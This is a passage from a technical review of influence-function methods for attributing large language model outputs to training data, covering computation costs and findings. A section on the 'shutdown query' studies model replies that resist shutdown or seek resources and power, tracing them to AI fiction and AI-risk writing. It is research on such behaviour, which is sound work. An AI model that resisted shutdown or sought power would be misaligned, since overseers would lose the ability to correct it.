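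None of these experiments changes an eigenmode to see how the network's behaviour changes. Lin acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, and Adam and colleagues say the same of their evidence on the loss kernel. A direct test would be to alter the weights along the parameter direction that corresponds to a mode and check whether the matching ability degrades more than other abilities. For influence functions, a more relevant test would be to remove the training examples with the largest entries in a mode, retrain, and check whether the feature disappears. Lin suggests that the kernel might help identify which examples contribute to a feature, but leaves this to future work.

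## Computing influence in models with billions of parameters

The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter, so a large language model's Hessian is far too big to store. A single layer that turns 4,096 inputs into 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and would need more than a petabyte at four bytes each. The kernel form does not help, because a language model's kernel matrix has a row for every possible token at every prediction.

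The formula uses the inverse Hessian only through its product with a gradient, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Researchers usually compute this product once for the query and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. The two large computations that remain are the inverse-Hessian-vector product for each query and the gradient of every training example they search. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars for the models of 2023.

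### Iterative solvers

Koh and Liang used an iterative algorithm called LiSSA. To find r = (G + λI)⁻¹v for a gradient v, the algorithm starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly:

r ← r + α(v − (G + λI)r)

The correction reaches zero when (G + λI)r equals v. Each step needs only the product of G and a vector, which automatic differentiation can estimate from a batch of data without computing G in full.

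The step size α has to be small enough to avoid overshooting in the most sharply curved direction, which makes progress slow in flat directions. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, with no damping and α = 0.09, the component along the first direction reaches 99% of its final value after two steps, while the component along the second takes about 510 steps. According to Grosse and colleagues, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient, and has to start again for every query. Before their work, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

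### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues replaced G with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), an approximation that takes little compute to invert. Other researchers had developed it to train networks faster. It relies on the structure of gradients in a linear layer. If a is the list of the layer's inputs at one token and s is the gradient with respect to its outputs, then the gradient for the weight from input j to output i is sᵢaⱼ. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two lists of 4,096 numbers therefore determine all 16.8 million entries of the gradient.

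An older method, K-FAC, uses this structure to make two approximations. It ignores interactions between layers, and it treats a and s as statistically independent within each layer. The average of a product then becomes a product of averages:

G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ssᵀ

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A and S have 16.8 million entries each, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for the full block. EK-FAC starts from these two matrices:

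1. Run text through the model, sample a next token at each position from the model's own predictions, and compute gradients for the sampled tokens. Using the tokens that actually came next would give a different matrix from G.
2. Average aaᵀ and ssᵀ over the data to get A and S for each layer.
3. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Each pair, with one eigenvector from A and one from S, gives an eigenvector of A ⊗ S.
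4. Re-estimate the eigenvalue for each pair as the average squared component of the sampled gradients along that direction.
5. Add the damping λ to every eigenvalue.
6. To apply the inverse to a gradient, write the gradient in terms of these eigenvectors, divide each component by its damped eigenvalue, and convert back.

With the eigenvectors as the columns of Q and the new eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, the last step is

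(G + λI)⁻¹v ≈ Q(Λ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀv

EK-FAC differs from K-FAC in the fourth step. Suppose a layer has a single weight. Half the tokens have a = 3 and s = 1, and the other half have a = 1 and s = 3. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 5 × 5 = 25, while EK-FAC averages a²s² directly and gets 9. In a layer with many weights, EK-FAC still takes its eigenvectors from A and S, so some error remains.

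A language model's gradient for a whole sequence is a sum over tokens. Grosse and colleagues treat the tokens as independent when they compute A and S, but use the exact sum in the fourth step, so the eigenvalues, but not the eigenvectors, reflect correlations between tokens.

EK-FAC stores about three numbers per weight for a square layer and more for a rectangular one. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues split each layer into smaller blocks to save memory. They also computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention weights as fixed, so their scores miss any influence through those weights. Because the approximation ignores interactions between layers, each score is a sum of one term per layer, and these terms show how much each layer contributes to an example's influence.

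### Filtering and query batching

EK-FAC makes the inverse-Hessian-vector product cheap, so the training gradients become the main cost. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing it.

One method was to filter the text before computing any gradients. TF-IDF, a standard technique in document search, scores a passage by the tokens it shares with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. The team then computed influence for only the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences. The filter takes little compute, but it favours passages that share wording with the query. It will probably remove passages that share an idea with the query but few of its words, even if the model has generalised from them, and these are some of the cases that interest safety researchers most.

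The other was to search unfiltered text for many queries at once. A training sequence's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the team could compute it once and compare it with every query held in memory. A query's inverse-Hessian-vector product has one entry for each weight it covers, but Grosse and colleagues found that they could replace each layer's part with a rank-32 matrix with little change in the scores. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, storing the rank-32 matrix takes about 262,000 numbers, 64 times fewer than the full matrix, so hundreds of queries fit in memory.

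Grosse et al. (2023) estimated that for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered training sequences would include ten with influence scores as high as the top ten found with TF-IDF filtering. They searched at least 10 million sequences in most of their experiments.

An accuracy test compared each method's scores for 500 training examples with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), on several small regression and image tasks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the PBRF about equally well, and both matched it better than the gradient dot product did. For ten queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit it. In the language model, the sequences ranked highest by the dot product had no noticeable connection with the query, while those ranked highest by EK-FAC clearly shared tokens with it.

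This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the intended calculation, but the PBRF is not the same as the result of retraining. The team also had to approximate the PBRF for the language model, and their largest model was more than 60 times the size of the language model they checked.

### Random projection

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, shrink the gradients instead of approximating the Hessian layer by layer. Their method has five steps:

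1. Replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters, as in the kernel form. The output is the log-odds of the correct answer, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as inputs.
2. Multiply each gradient g by a random matrix P, which compresses it to k numbers, φ = Pᵀg.
3. Compute the score of example i for query x as φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(xᵢ)(1 − pᵢ). Here Φ has one row per training example, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example i.
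4. Repeat this for several models trained on random subsets of the data, and average the two parts of the formula over the models.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

The matrix to invert is only k by k, whatever the size of the model. The third step applies the Gauss–Newton influence formula to compressed gradients, with 1 − pᵢ as the residual. Park and colleagues left out the output curvatures and the correction for exact deletion because neither had much effect in their experiments.

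They tested TRAK on image classifiers and on BERT, training five models on each of 100 random halves of the training data. Its linear datamodelling scores were much higher than those of earlier influence function methods and comparable to those of datamodels, which needed more than 100 times as much computation on average. The comparison may slightly overstate TRAK's performance, because the fifth step chooses the amount of shrinkage that gives the highest linear datamodelling score on a set of trained models.

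Park and colleagues justify the projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection to enough dimensions roughly preserves dot products. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that this isn't sufficient, because influence also depends on the inverse of the curvature. For example, suppose two directions have curvatures 10 and 0.1, and the projection compresses every gradient to the sum of its two components. A gradient of (0, 1) becomes 1, and its dot product with itself is still 1. But the projection mixes the flat direction with the steep one, so the compressed curvature is 10.1 and the example's self-influence falls from 10 to about 0.1.

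Real projections keep many more dimensions than this, but *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that the projection still clearly degrades the ranking as k, the number of dimensions kept, gets smaller. The paper tests the steps separately and finds that linearising the model preserves much of the ranking.

Later methods project each layer's gradient separately. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) describes how LoGra and TrackStar compress both sides of each layer's gradient matrix. The gradient is built from the lists a and s, so compressing each to 64 numbers leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per layer instead of 16.8 million. LoRIF saves more storage by keeping only low-rank factors of the compressed gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reduces gradients to one-bit projections in the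 basis of EK-FAC's eigenvectors.

### ASTRA

EK-FAC has an error that more computing time cannot remove. An iterative solver approaches the exact answer but is slow in flat directions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combine the two in a method called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer and uses EK-FAC's approximation Ĝ to rescale each correction:

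r ← r + α(Ĝ + λI)⁻¹(v − (G + λI)r)

Suppose a direction has curvature 0.1 but EK-FAC estimates it as 0.2. With no damping, a push of size 1 should give a displacement of 10, but EK-FAC gives 5. With α = 1, each ASTRA step halves the remaining error, so the estimate rises to 7.5, then 8.75. The plain solver in the earlier example removes only 0.9% of the error per step in this direction. In practice, Wang and colleagues used α = 0.01, and ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

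ASTRA was tested on small regression and image networks and on GPT-2, for which 1,000 models were fine-tuned to measure the true effects of removing data. It reached a linear datamodelling score of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. It improved on EK-FAC in almost every setting, most of all on the image classifier ResNet-9, where the averaged score rose from 0.25 to 0.6. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, so this gain is probably a poor guide to how much ASTRA would help with a transformer.

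Wang and colleagues also tested which directions matter for accuracy. On two image tasks, they kept only the part of the inverse-Hessian-vector product that lay along directions with curvature above a threshold. The linear datamodelling score dropped when they removed the flatter directions, and it kept rising as the solver progressed in those directions, even after the steep ones had converged. Flat directions correspond to weak kernel eigenmodes, so a method that keeps only the leading modes can lose accuracy. They used very little damping to make the effect visible.

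The same result helps explain why LiSSA has done poorly in some comparisons. Stopping the plain solver after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, a change that mostly affects the flat directions. With α = 0.09 and 100 steps, the extra damping is about 0.11, more than the curvature of the flat direction in the example. A researcher who stops early to save time therefore gets scores for a higher damping than they chose.

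### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They use the same covariance as the loss kernel, with weights w sampled near the trained ones, but φ can be any measured quantity. Giving example i a weight βᵢ multiplies the probability of w by a factor that contains exp(−βᵢℓᵢ(w)), where ℓᵢ is the example's loss. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to βᵢ then gives

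E[φ]E[ℓᵢ] − E[φℓᵢ] = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

So if φ tends to be high when the loss on example i is low, the example has positive influence on φ.

To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues start at the trained weights and take many small gradient steps, with added noise and a pull back towards those weights. At each recorded step, or draw, they compute the loss on every training example and query. The influence score for a training example and a query is the negative covariance of their losses across the draws.

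Sampling the weights can replace inverting the Hessian because the sampled weights vary most in the directions where the loss is flattest. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and nothing pulls the weights back towards the starting point, their variances in those directions are 0.1 and 10. The inverse Hessian would multiply a gradient's components by the same factors. The method also works for any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers.

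On ResNet-9 classifiers with about 2 million parameters, the sampling method matched EK-FAC within the margin of error on larger datasets and did slightly better on smaller ones. Both consistently beat gradient similarity and TRAK. EK-FAC was about five times faster on these small models, but sampling was about 100 times faster on the largest of a series of language models.

The language model comparison used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, a scale that favors sampling. It measured speed but didn't check the scores against retraining. Sampling took 2,000 draws, and each draw requires a forward pass for every training sequence. EK-FAC needs one gradient per sequence, which takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes. In a search through 10 million sequences, sampling would take several hundred times as much computation as EK-FAC, and the computation needed to fit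 EK-FAC would matter much less. Sampling also has its own errors, because the noisy steps may not explore the distribution properly, and Kreer and colleagues say there is not yet a rigorous way to choose its settings.

### TracIn and learned encoders

TracIn, the sum of gradient products over checkpoints, needs no solver, but it still needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint.

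Learned encoders estimate influence without most of the gradient computation. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small text encoder called AirRep to predict the results of retraining. They fine-tuned a language model with 500 million parameters on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples and measured its loss on held-out examples. They then trained the encoder to rank the subsets by how much each one lowered the loss on a given held-out example. The encoder turns a new training example into 384 numbers, and the example's score comes from comparing these with the query's numbers.

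Sun and colleagues tested it on four fine-tuning datasets that they had kept out of the encoder's training:

| Method | Numbers stored per example | Average LDS | LDS on SafeRLHF | LDS on Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 18,432 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LoGra, small | 1,152 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| LoGra, large | 18,432 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Encoder before training | 384 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
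| AirRep | 384 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

LDS is the linear datamodelling score. AirRep's advantage over LoGra is large on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies, but close to zero on Tulu, a mixed set of instructions. The untrained encoder, which measures only how similar two texts are, does as well as LoGra on SafeRLHF, so a method can get a respectable score on such a dataset without any information about the model. All the scores are fairly low, and even the best method here is far from ranking the retrained models reliably.

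Kachler and colleagues train their encoder on gradient similarities instead, which avoids the thousands of fine-tuning runs. The encoder scores examples 35 times faster than LoGra on a language model with 4 billion parameters. But it learns to imitate a score that omits the inverse Hessian, so even a perfect imitation would have that score's errors. Its accuracy also drops sharply on kinds of text not in its training data.

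### Comparing the costs

| Method | One-off cost | Cost per training example | Cost per query | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | None | One gradient | Often thousands of solver steps | Stopping early adds damping |
| EK-FAC | Two factors per layer; time grows with the cube of layer width | One gradient for a whole batch of queries | One gradient and some matrix products | No interactions between layers; eigenvectors from A ⊗ S |
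| ASTRA | Same as EK-FAC | One gradient | EK-FAC plus a few hundred solver steps | Noise left by the solver |
| TRAK | Several trained models | One compressed gradient per model | One compressed gradient per model | Random projection |
| LoGra | Curvature of the compressed gradients | One compressed gradient | One compressed gradient | Separate projection of each layer |
| Bayesian influence | None | One forward pass per draw | One forward pass per draw | Limited and possibly biased sampling |
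| TracIn | Saved checkpoints | One gradient per checkpoint | One gradient per checkpoint | No curvature |
| AirRep | 10,000 short fine-tuning runs | One pass through a small encoder | One pass through a small encoder | Learned from other data |

The best choice depends partly on whether the queries are known in advance. With EK-FAC, a query added later requires computing all the training gradients again, because full gradients are too large to store. Compressed gradients are small enough to store and reuse for later queries. At two bytes per number, 10 million sequences would take about 370 gigabytes with the larger LoGra setting and about 8 gigabytes with AirRep.

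### Do better Hessian approximations give better attribution?

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compares the exact Hessian with a series of approximations, down to K-FAC, and measures each one's curvature error and linear datamodelling score. A smaller curvature error consistently came with a higher score. The exact Hessian scored at least as high as the full Gauss–Newton matrix, followed by Gauss–Newton without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The gaps grew with the network's depth but not its width.

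Dropping the eigenvalue correction, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC, accounted for between 41% and 60% of the total curvature error in three settings. But the size of an error did not determine how much it hurt attribution. In one setting, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused less than 4% of the curvature error but about 72% of the fall in the linear datamodelling score, which measures how well attributions predict the effects of retraining.

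Two other results support the general pattern. ASTRA's gains over EK-FAC come from solving the same equation more accurately with the same damping. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) finds that the eigenvalue correction improved attribution in image generators in every configuration, though it did not measure the curvature error itself. However, *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that the correction "does not clearly improve attribution" in its experiments, which applied K-FAC to compressed gradients. The compression may already have lost the detail that the correction would restore.

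All the evidence on curvature error and retraining comes from models small enough to retrain many times. It gives a good reason to prefer EK-FAC to K-FAC or a plain dot product, but it doesn't show how much accuracy EK-FAC loses in a model with 52 billion parameters.

### How damping and normalisation change the ranking

Damping, which papers often treat as a detail, can change which training examples rank highest because it reduces the contribution of weak eigenmodes. Suppose one training example pushes the parameters by 5 along a direction with curvature 10, another pushes them by 0.2 along a direction with curvature 0.1, and the query is equally sensitive to both directions. Without damping, the scores are 0.5 and 2, so the second example ranks first. With damping of λ = 1, they are about 0.45 and 0.18, and the order reverses.

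Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. Here λ would be about 0.5, and the first training example would rank first. A few very large eigenvalues can greatly raise the average, so many directions in a real layer may have curvatures well below λ and contribute little to the influence estimate.

Normalisation divides each gradient by its length, so that the score depends only on direction. Suppose two training examples have gradients of length 10 and 1, and both gradients have a cosine of 0.5 with the query's. The first example's dot product is ten times larger, but after normalisation the two scores are equal. Without this step, a few examples with unusually large gradients can rank near the top for many unrelated queries. The version of LoGra that Sun and colleagues tested normalises gradients after applying the square root of the inverse Hessian.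 Kreer and colleagues similarly convert covariances to correlations for their visual comparisons.

In the kernel form, with squared error and a single output, an example's loss gradient is proportional to its residual, so normalising the gradient removes the residual's size and keeps only its sign. An example the model fits almost perfectly then counts as much as one it fits badly. This may help find examples that the model learned from early in training and now fits well, whose ordinary influence scores are close to zero. But the normalised score no longer estimates how much φ would change if the example had more weight, so adding up such scores does not predict the effect of removing a group of documents.

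Software makes these choices easy to vary. The data attribution library Bergson offers six kinds of curvature estimate, including K-FAC, EK-FAC and the running averages that an optimiser such as Adam keeps during training. Its documentation, *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, describes damping as a setting and unit normalisation as a heuristic that some methods add. Two papers can therefore use "influence functions" on the same model and query but list different documents.

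## What influence functions have found in large language models

Retraining a large language model to check an influence score usually takes too much compute, so researchers instead rank real training text by its influence on a chosen output and read the highest-ranked text. Grosse and colleagues were the first to do this with models of this size, using four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

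The queries included one-line facts, famous quotations, school maths problems, code, translation, and replies in which an AI assistant plays a character. Many of the replies came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the researchers measured which training text made those replies more likely in the four smaller models, which had not been fine-tuned. The scores therefore help explain why a pretrained model might produce a reply, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave that reply rather than another.

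### How many sequences an output depends on

A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of the reply by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. For the eight queries Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1, which is equivalent to a 10% increase in probability. A reply of 50 tokens that each had a probability of one half would have a log-probability of about −35. A handful of sequences with scores this low can't account for that, so the team concluded these outputs drew on many sequences that each contributed a little.

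Influence is still spread very unevenly across training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The team calls this a crude measure because it leaves out negative scores. If many small scores are noise that would cancel out, counting only the positive ones makes influence look more evenly spread than it is.

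The highest scores roughly follow a power law, in which the number of sequences above a given score falls as a fixed power of that score. For the shutdown query, the fitted power law has an infinite standard deviation. If it also holds beyond the text searched, searching ten times as much text should typically turn up a top score more than three times as high. The most influential sequence found in a partial search is therefore probably not the most influential in the training data.

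Apart from famous quotations, the team found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. They mainly searched text filtered for shared words, where copying should be easiest to spot. To check that the method could detect copying, they also ran six queries based on well-known passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, and each time the top sequences contained the passage. Because famous passages appear many times in the training data, this check is weaker evidence that the method can detect copying from documents the model saw only once or twice.

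### From shared words to shared themes

The clearest pattern was that the most influential sequences changed with model size. In the smallest model they often shared only a few words with the query, while in the largest they tended to share its subject or the kind of task.

| Query | Sequence for the 810-million-parameter model | Sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| A sum about a girl selling clips | A legal text about clips that hold up a lift | A worked explanation of average numbers of friends |
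| Unfinished search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A working version of the same algorithm in another programming language |
| A reply rejecting a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | A passage containing "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing objectives for AI agents |
| A comic account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback | A satire of Brexit |

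Simple facts were an exception, because even the smallest model's most influential training sequences often contained the information needed. *Under the Influence* describes Grosse's team as finding that surface features drive influence more than meaning does. That fits many of the smallest model's results but not those reported for the largest.

Grosse and colleagues found a similar change across languages. They took the ten English sequences with the most influence on the shutdown query and on a query about the composition of water, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size, and shared words can't easily explain this increase.

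Observational studies are best suited to comparisons like these. The queries stay the same while the model changes, so a large difference in the rankings probably reflects a difference between the models. However, the largest model needed a coarser approximation to the Hessian, which could also affect its rankings.

The team also filtered the sequences they showed. Sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so the team marked them as spurious and usually showed the next one instead. They don't know whether such sequences reflect errors in the method or real influence. Removing them makes the lists look more meaningful, but the team applied the same rule to every model, so the filtering is unlikely to explain the whole change with model size. As a further check, crowdworkers read the top sequences for seven queries without knowing where the text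 came from, and judged most of them relevant.

### Where in the network influence comes from

Grosse and colleagues split the influence scores by layer and found that, averaged over 50 queries, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly from the bottom layers to the top. Influence was less even for individual queries, coming mostly from the upper layers for quotations and simple facts, and mostly from the middle layers for maths, code and translation.

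Restricting the calculation to one part of the network changed which training text ranked first. For a query ending with "the Consumer Price Index", the top sequences for the lower and upper layers repeated that phrase, while the top sequence for the middle layers discussed other economic indicators without mentioning it. Using only the final layer to save time may therefore miss more abstract kinds of influence.

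### Sensitivity to word order

The team noticed that influential sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. They tested whether this order mattered using invented facts, so that the model couldn't already know the answer. One query stated that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Training sentences that put the office first had high influence on this query, even when reworded, while sentences that began with the name had much less.

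The reversed sentences still had some influence, but deleting the words about the presidency did not change it. The influence therefore seems to have come from the name alone rather than from the link between the name and the office.

Translation showed the same pattern. The team reports that for a query that translated English into Mandarin, putting the Mandarin first reduced the influence of the top sequences by at least a factor of ten. The example printed in the paper shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English added little once the order was reversed.

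Grosse and colleagues suggest this happens because a network represents input words in its lower layers and computes its predictions in its upper layers. An update that improves its prediction of "George Washington" would then change different weights from one that improves how it represents the name as input. They stress that this result is about influence functions, which describe small changes near the final weights. A model might still learn to connect the two orders over a whole training run.

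This experiment goes further than reading a list, because the team changed one property of the text and measured the effect on the score. It is good evidence of what affects the score, but not of what retraining would do.

### What the shutdown query shows about motives

For the shutdown dialogue, the most influential training sequence for the largest model is a science fiction scene in which a crew is about to leave behind a ship's computer named Hal. Hal asks why, and one crew member suspects that it is lonely. The next sequence describes a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In the text filtered for shared words, the most influential sequence is an imagined conversation between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses.

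Most of the largest model's top sequences were science fiction about lifelike AIs, often with some desire for self-preservation. The smallest model's top sequences included a history of Anglican bishops in colonial America and an article on Israeli coalition politics. Words such as "continue" and "existing" linked these sequences to the query.

Two similar replies gave a ruthless plan for making paperclips and announced a goal of gaining resources and power, respectively. For the largest model, almost all the highest-scoring training sequences were articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One warns that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch. If the scores are right, training on warnings about such behaviour made the model more likely to describe itself that way.

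Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating, at a fairly abstract level, the behaviour of characters and agents it had read about. They found no training text about complex plans among the most influential sequences, and they consider this weak evidence against sophisticated planning. But they acknowledge that if the model had learned to plan from very many examples, the influence might be spread so thinly that no single sequence stood out. They prefer imitation because it is the simpler explanation.

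The rankings are evidence against direct copying, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the model had anything like a motive. Suppose one model has learned only how fictional computers talk when someone is about to switch them off, while another has learned from the same stories to avoid shutdown in general. The scene with Hal could rank highly for both, so we can't tell from the rankings whether a model learned to imitate these characters or to avoid shutdown more generally.

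It is also unclear which part of the reply the scene with Hal affects, because the score measures the probability of the whole reply, including its tone, use of the first person and many ordinary words. The desert passage might rank highly because of its survival theme, or because of a stylistic feature that readers overlook.

As a check, researchers could run the same search for a reply that accepts the shutdown. If the scene with Hal scored just as highly, it would be contributing to the topic rather than the refusal. To investigate a motive, they could use queries in which a model acts to prevent a shutdown without talking about its feelings, and see whether the same text is influential.

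### Reasoning questions and factual questions

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to test whether a model solves simple maths problems by retrieving answers from its training data. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. For each model they wrote 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 reasoning questions of types it got right at least 80% of the time. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or the solution of a linear equation.

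The team ranked 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, sampled from throughout pretraining. They took the document gradients from the pretrained models and the query gradients from the fine-tuned versions, which are better at following instructions. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the answer's negative log-probability.

If a model had learned a general procedure, the same documents should help with many problems of the same type. Consistent with this, Ruis and colleagues found that document scores for two questions of the same reasoning type were usually correlated, most strongly for the larger model's slope questions, while scores for different factual questions mostly were not. The correlation largely disappeared for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, although some of the correlation between reasoning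 questions did seem to come from the format of the worked steps.

The contrast with factual questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because questions about the tallest mountain and the opening of a library are unlikely to depend on the same documents, even if a model answers both by the same method. It would be fairer to compare several questions about a single subject.

The team then searched the top 500 documents, or 0.01% of the sample, and found the answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found answers only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample did contain such answers, since a partial search of the other documents found at least one of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

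Text that showed how to do the calculation did rank highly. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as they would by chance. Code was also common among the documents with the most negative influence, so the result does not mean that adding code always helps.

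Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents, which differs from how they retrieve facts. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the answer's log-probability, which supports this conclusion. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, whereas one might expect a smaller share if reasoning drew on a broader set of documents. The team says this may be noise.

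They also consider whether the models instead retrieve their answers from rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely because the arithmetic problems are so simple, the top documents are clearly relevant, and the correlations are strong. Still, the search covered only part of the pretraining data, and documents outside the sample have no scores.

Saturation is another possible explanation for the difference between sums and facts. Text that a model already predicts well has almost no influence, even if the model originally learned from it. The models may have learned thoroughly that 7 − 4 is 3 but learned an obscure fact only partly, so some of the difference may come from this and not from how they produce the answers.

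### Text that states a fact and text that influences it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the sampling problem by searching everything their model had seen. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on English C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient once and stores it for later queries:

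1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage, or on the query's answer.
2. Divide each entry by √V, its typical size during training, which the optimiser has already estimated.
3. Apply a random projection P that compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply by R^(−½), where R is a matrix that approximates the curvature of the compressed gradients.
5. Divide by the length of the result, so that only its direction matters.

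The score is the dot product of the two final vectors. Each vector contains a factor of R^(−½), so the product contains R⁻¹, which replaces the inverse Hessian in the influence formula. The stored vectors take up 87 terabytes.

R is a weighted average of two matrices, one computed from the training gradients and the other from the query gradients. All the queries follow templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and without the second matrix many of the top passages merely resembled the template. Including the query gradients reduces the weight of what the queries have in common. This improved the results, but R no longer estimates only the curvature of the training loss, so the scores are further from the counterfactual that the influence formula is meant to estimate.

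Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model, on 5,415 facts. Another language model judged whether the top passages for each fact stated it. To test whether those passages affected the 8-billion-parameter model, they took one more training step on each of the top ten passages separately and averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer.

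| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a text-similarity model | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The gradient dot product and gradient cosine in the table are simplified versions of TrackStar. Both omit R, and the dot product also omits the final division by length. The dot product's very low scores show how much normalisation matters in a search of this size.

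BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but TrackStar is better at finding text that makes the model more likely to produce that fact. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the answer by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact.

This measure of influence favours gradient methods, since the effect of a single training step from the final weights is almost exactly what they estimate. It does not show whether the model first learned the fact from those passages, or what would happen if they were missing from the training data.

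Part of BM25's advantage comes from the task. A passage that states a fact usually names both of the things it relates, which is what a keyword search looks for. But Chang and colleagues also found several reasons why a passage can influence an answer without stating it:

- It may make the answer more likely in general. Of TrackStar's top passages, 62% contained at least part of the answer, and a model that often reads "New York" may guess it for any question about a city.
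- It may support a guess. For a question about where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different person called Alemayehu. The model may have linked the name with Ethiopia and guessed Addis Ababa, which was correct.
- It may supply one step of an inference. A passage saying that someone was born in Amsterdam supports the answer that his native language is Dutch.

Other top passages were irrelevant, including a podcast description that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was formed. The share of supporting passages also dropped for the most common facts. The team thinks saturation may be partly responsible, because the model learned these facts early and their gradients had shrunk by the end of training.

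As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages more often stated the fact being queried. The TrackStar team takes this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that supports their answers. Similarly, Grosse's team found that influential text was more clearly connected to the query in larger models.

For 1,592 questions where the model's answer was marked wrong, Chang and colleagues searched for the sources of that answer. They found text supporting it in 28.5% of cases, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model's answer for Ricky Gervais was "actor", while the dataset's was "comedian". More often the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations.

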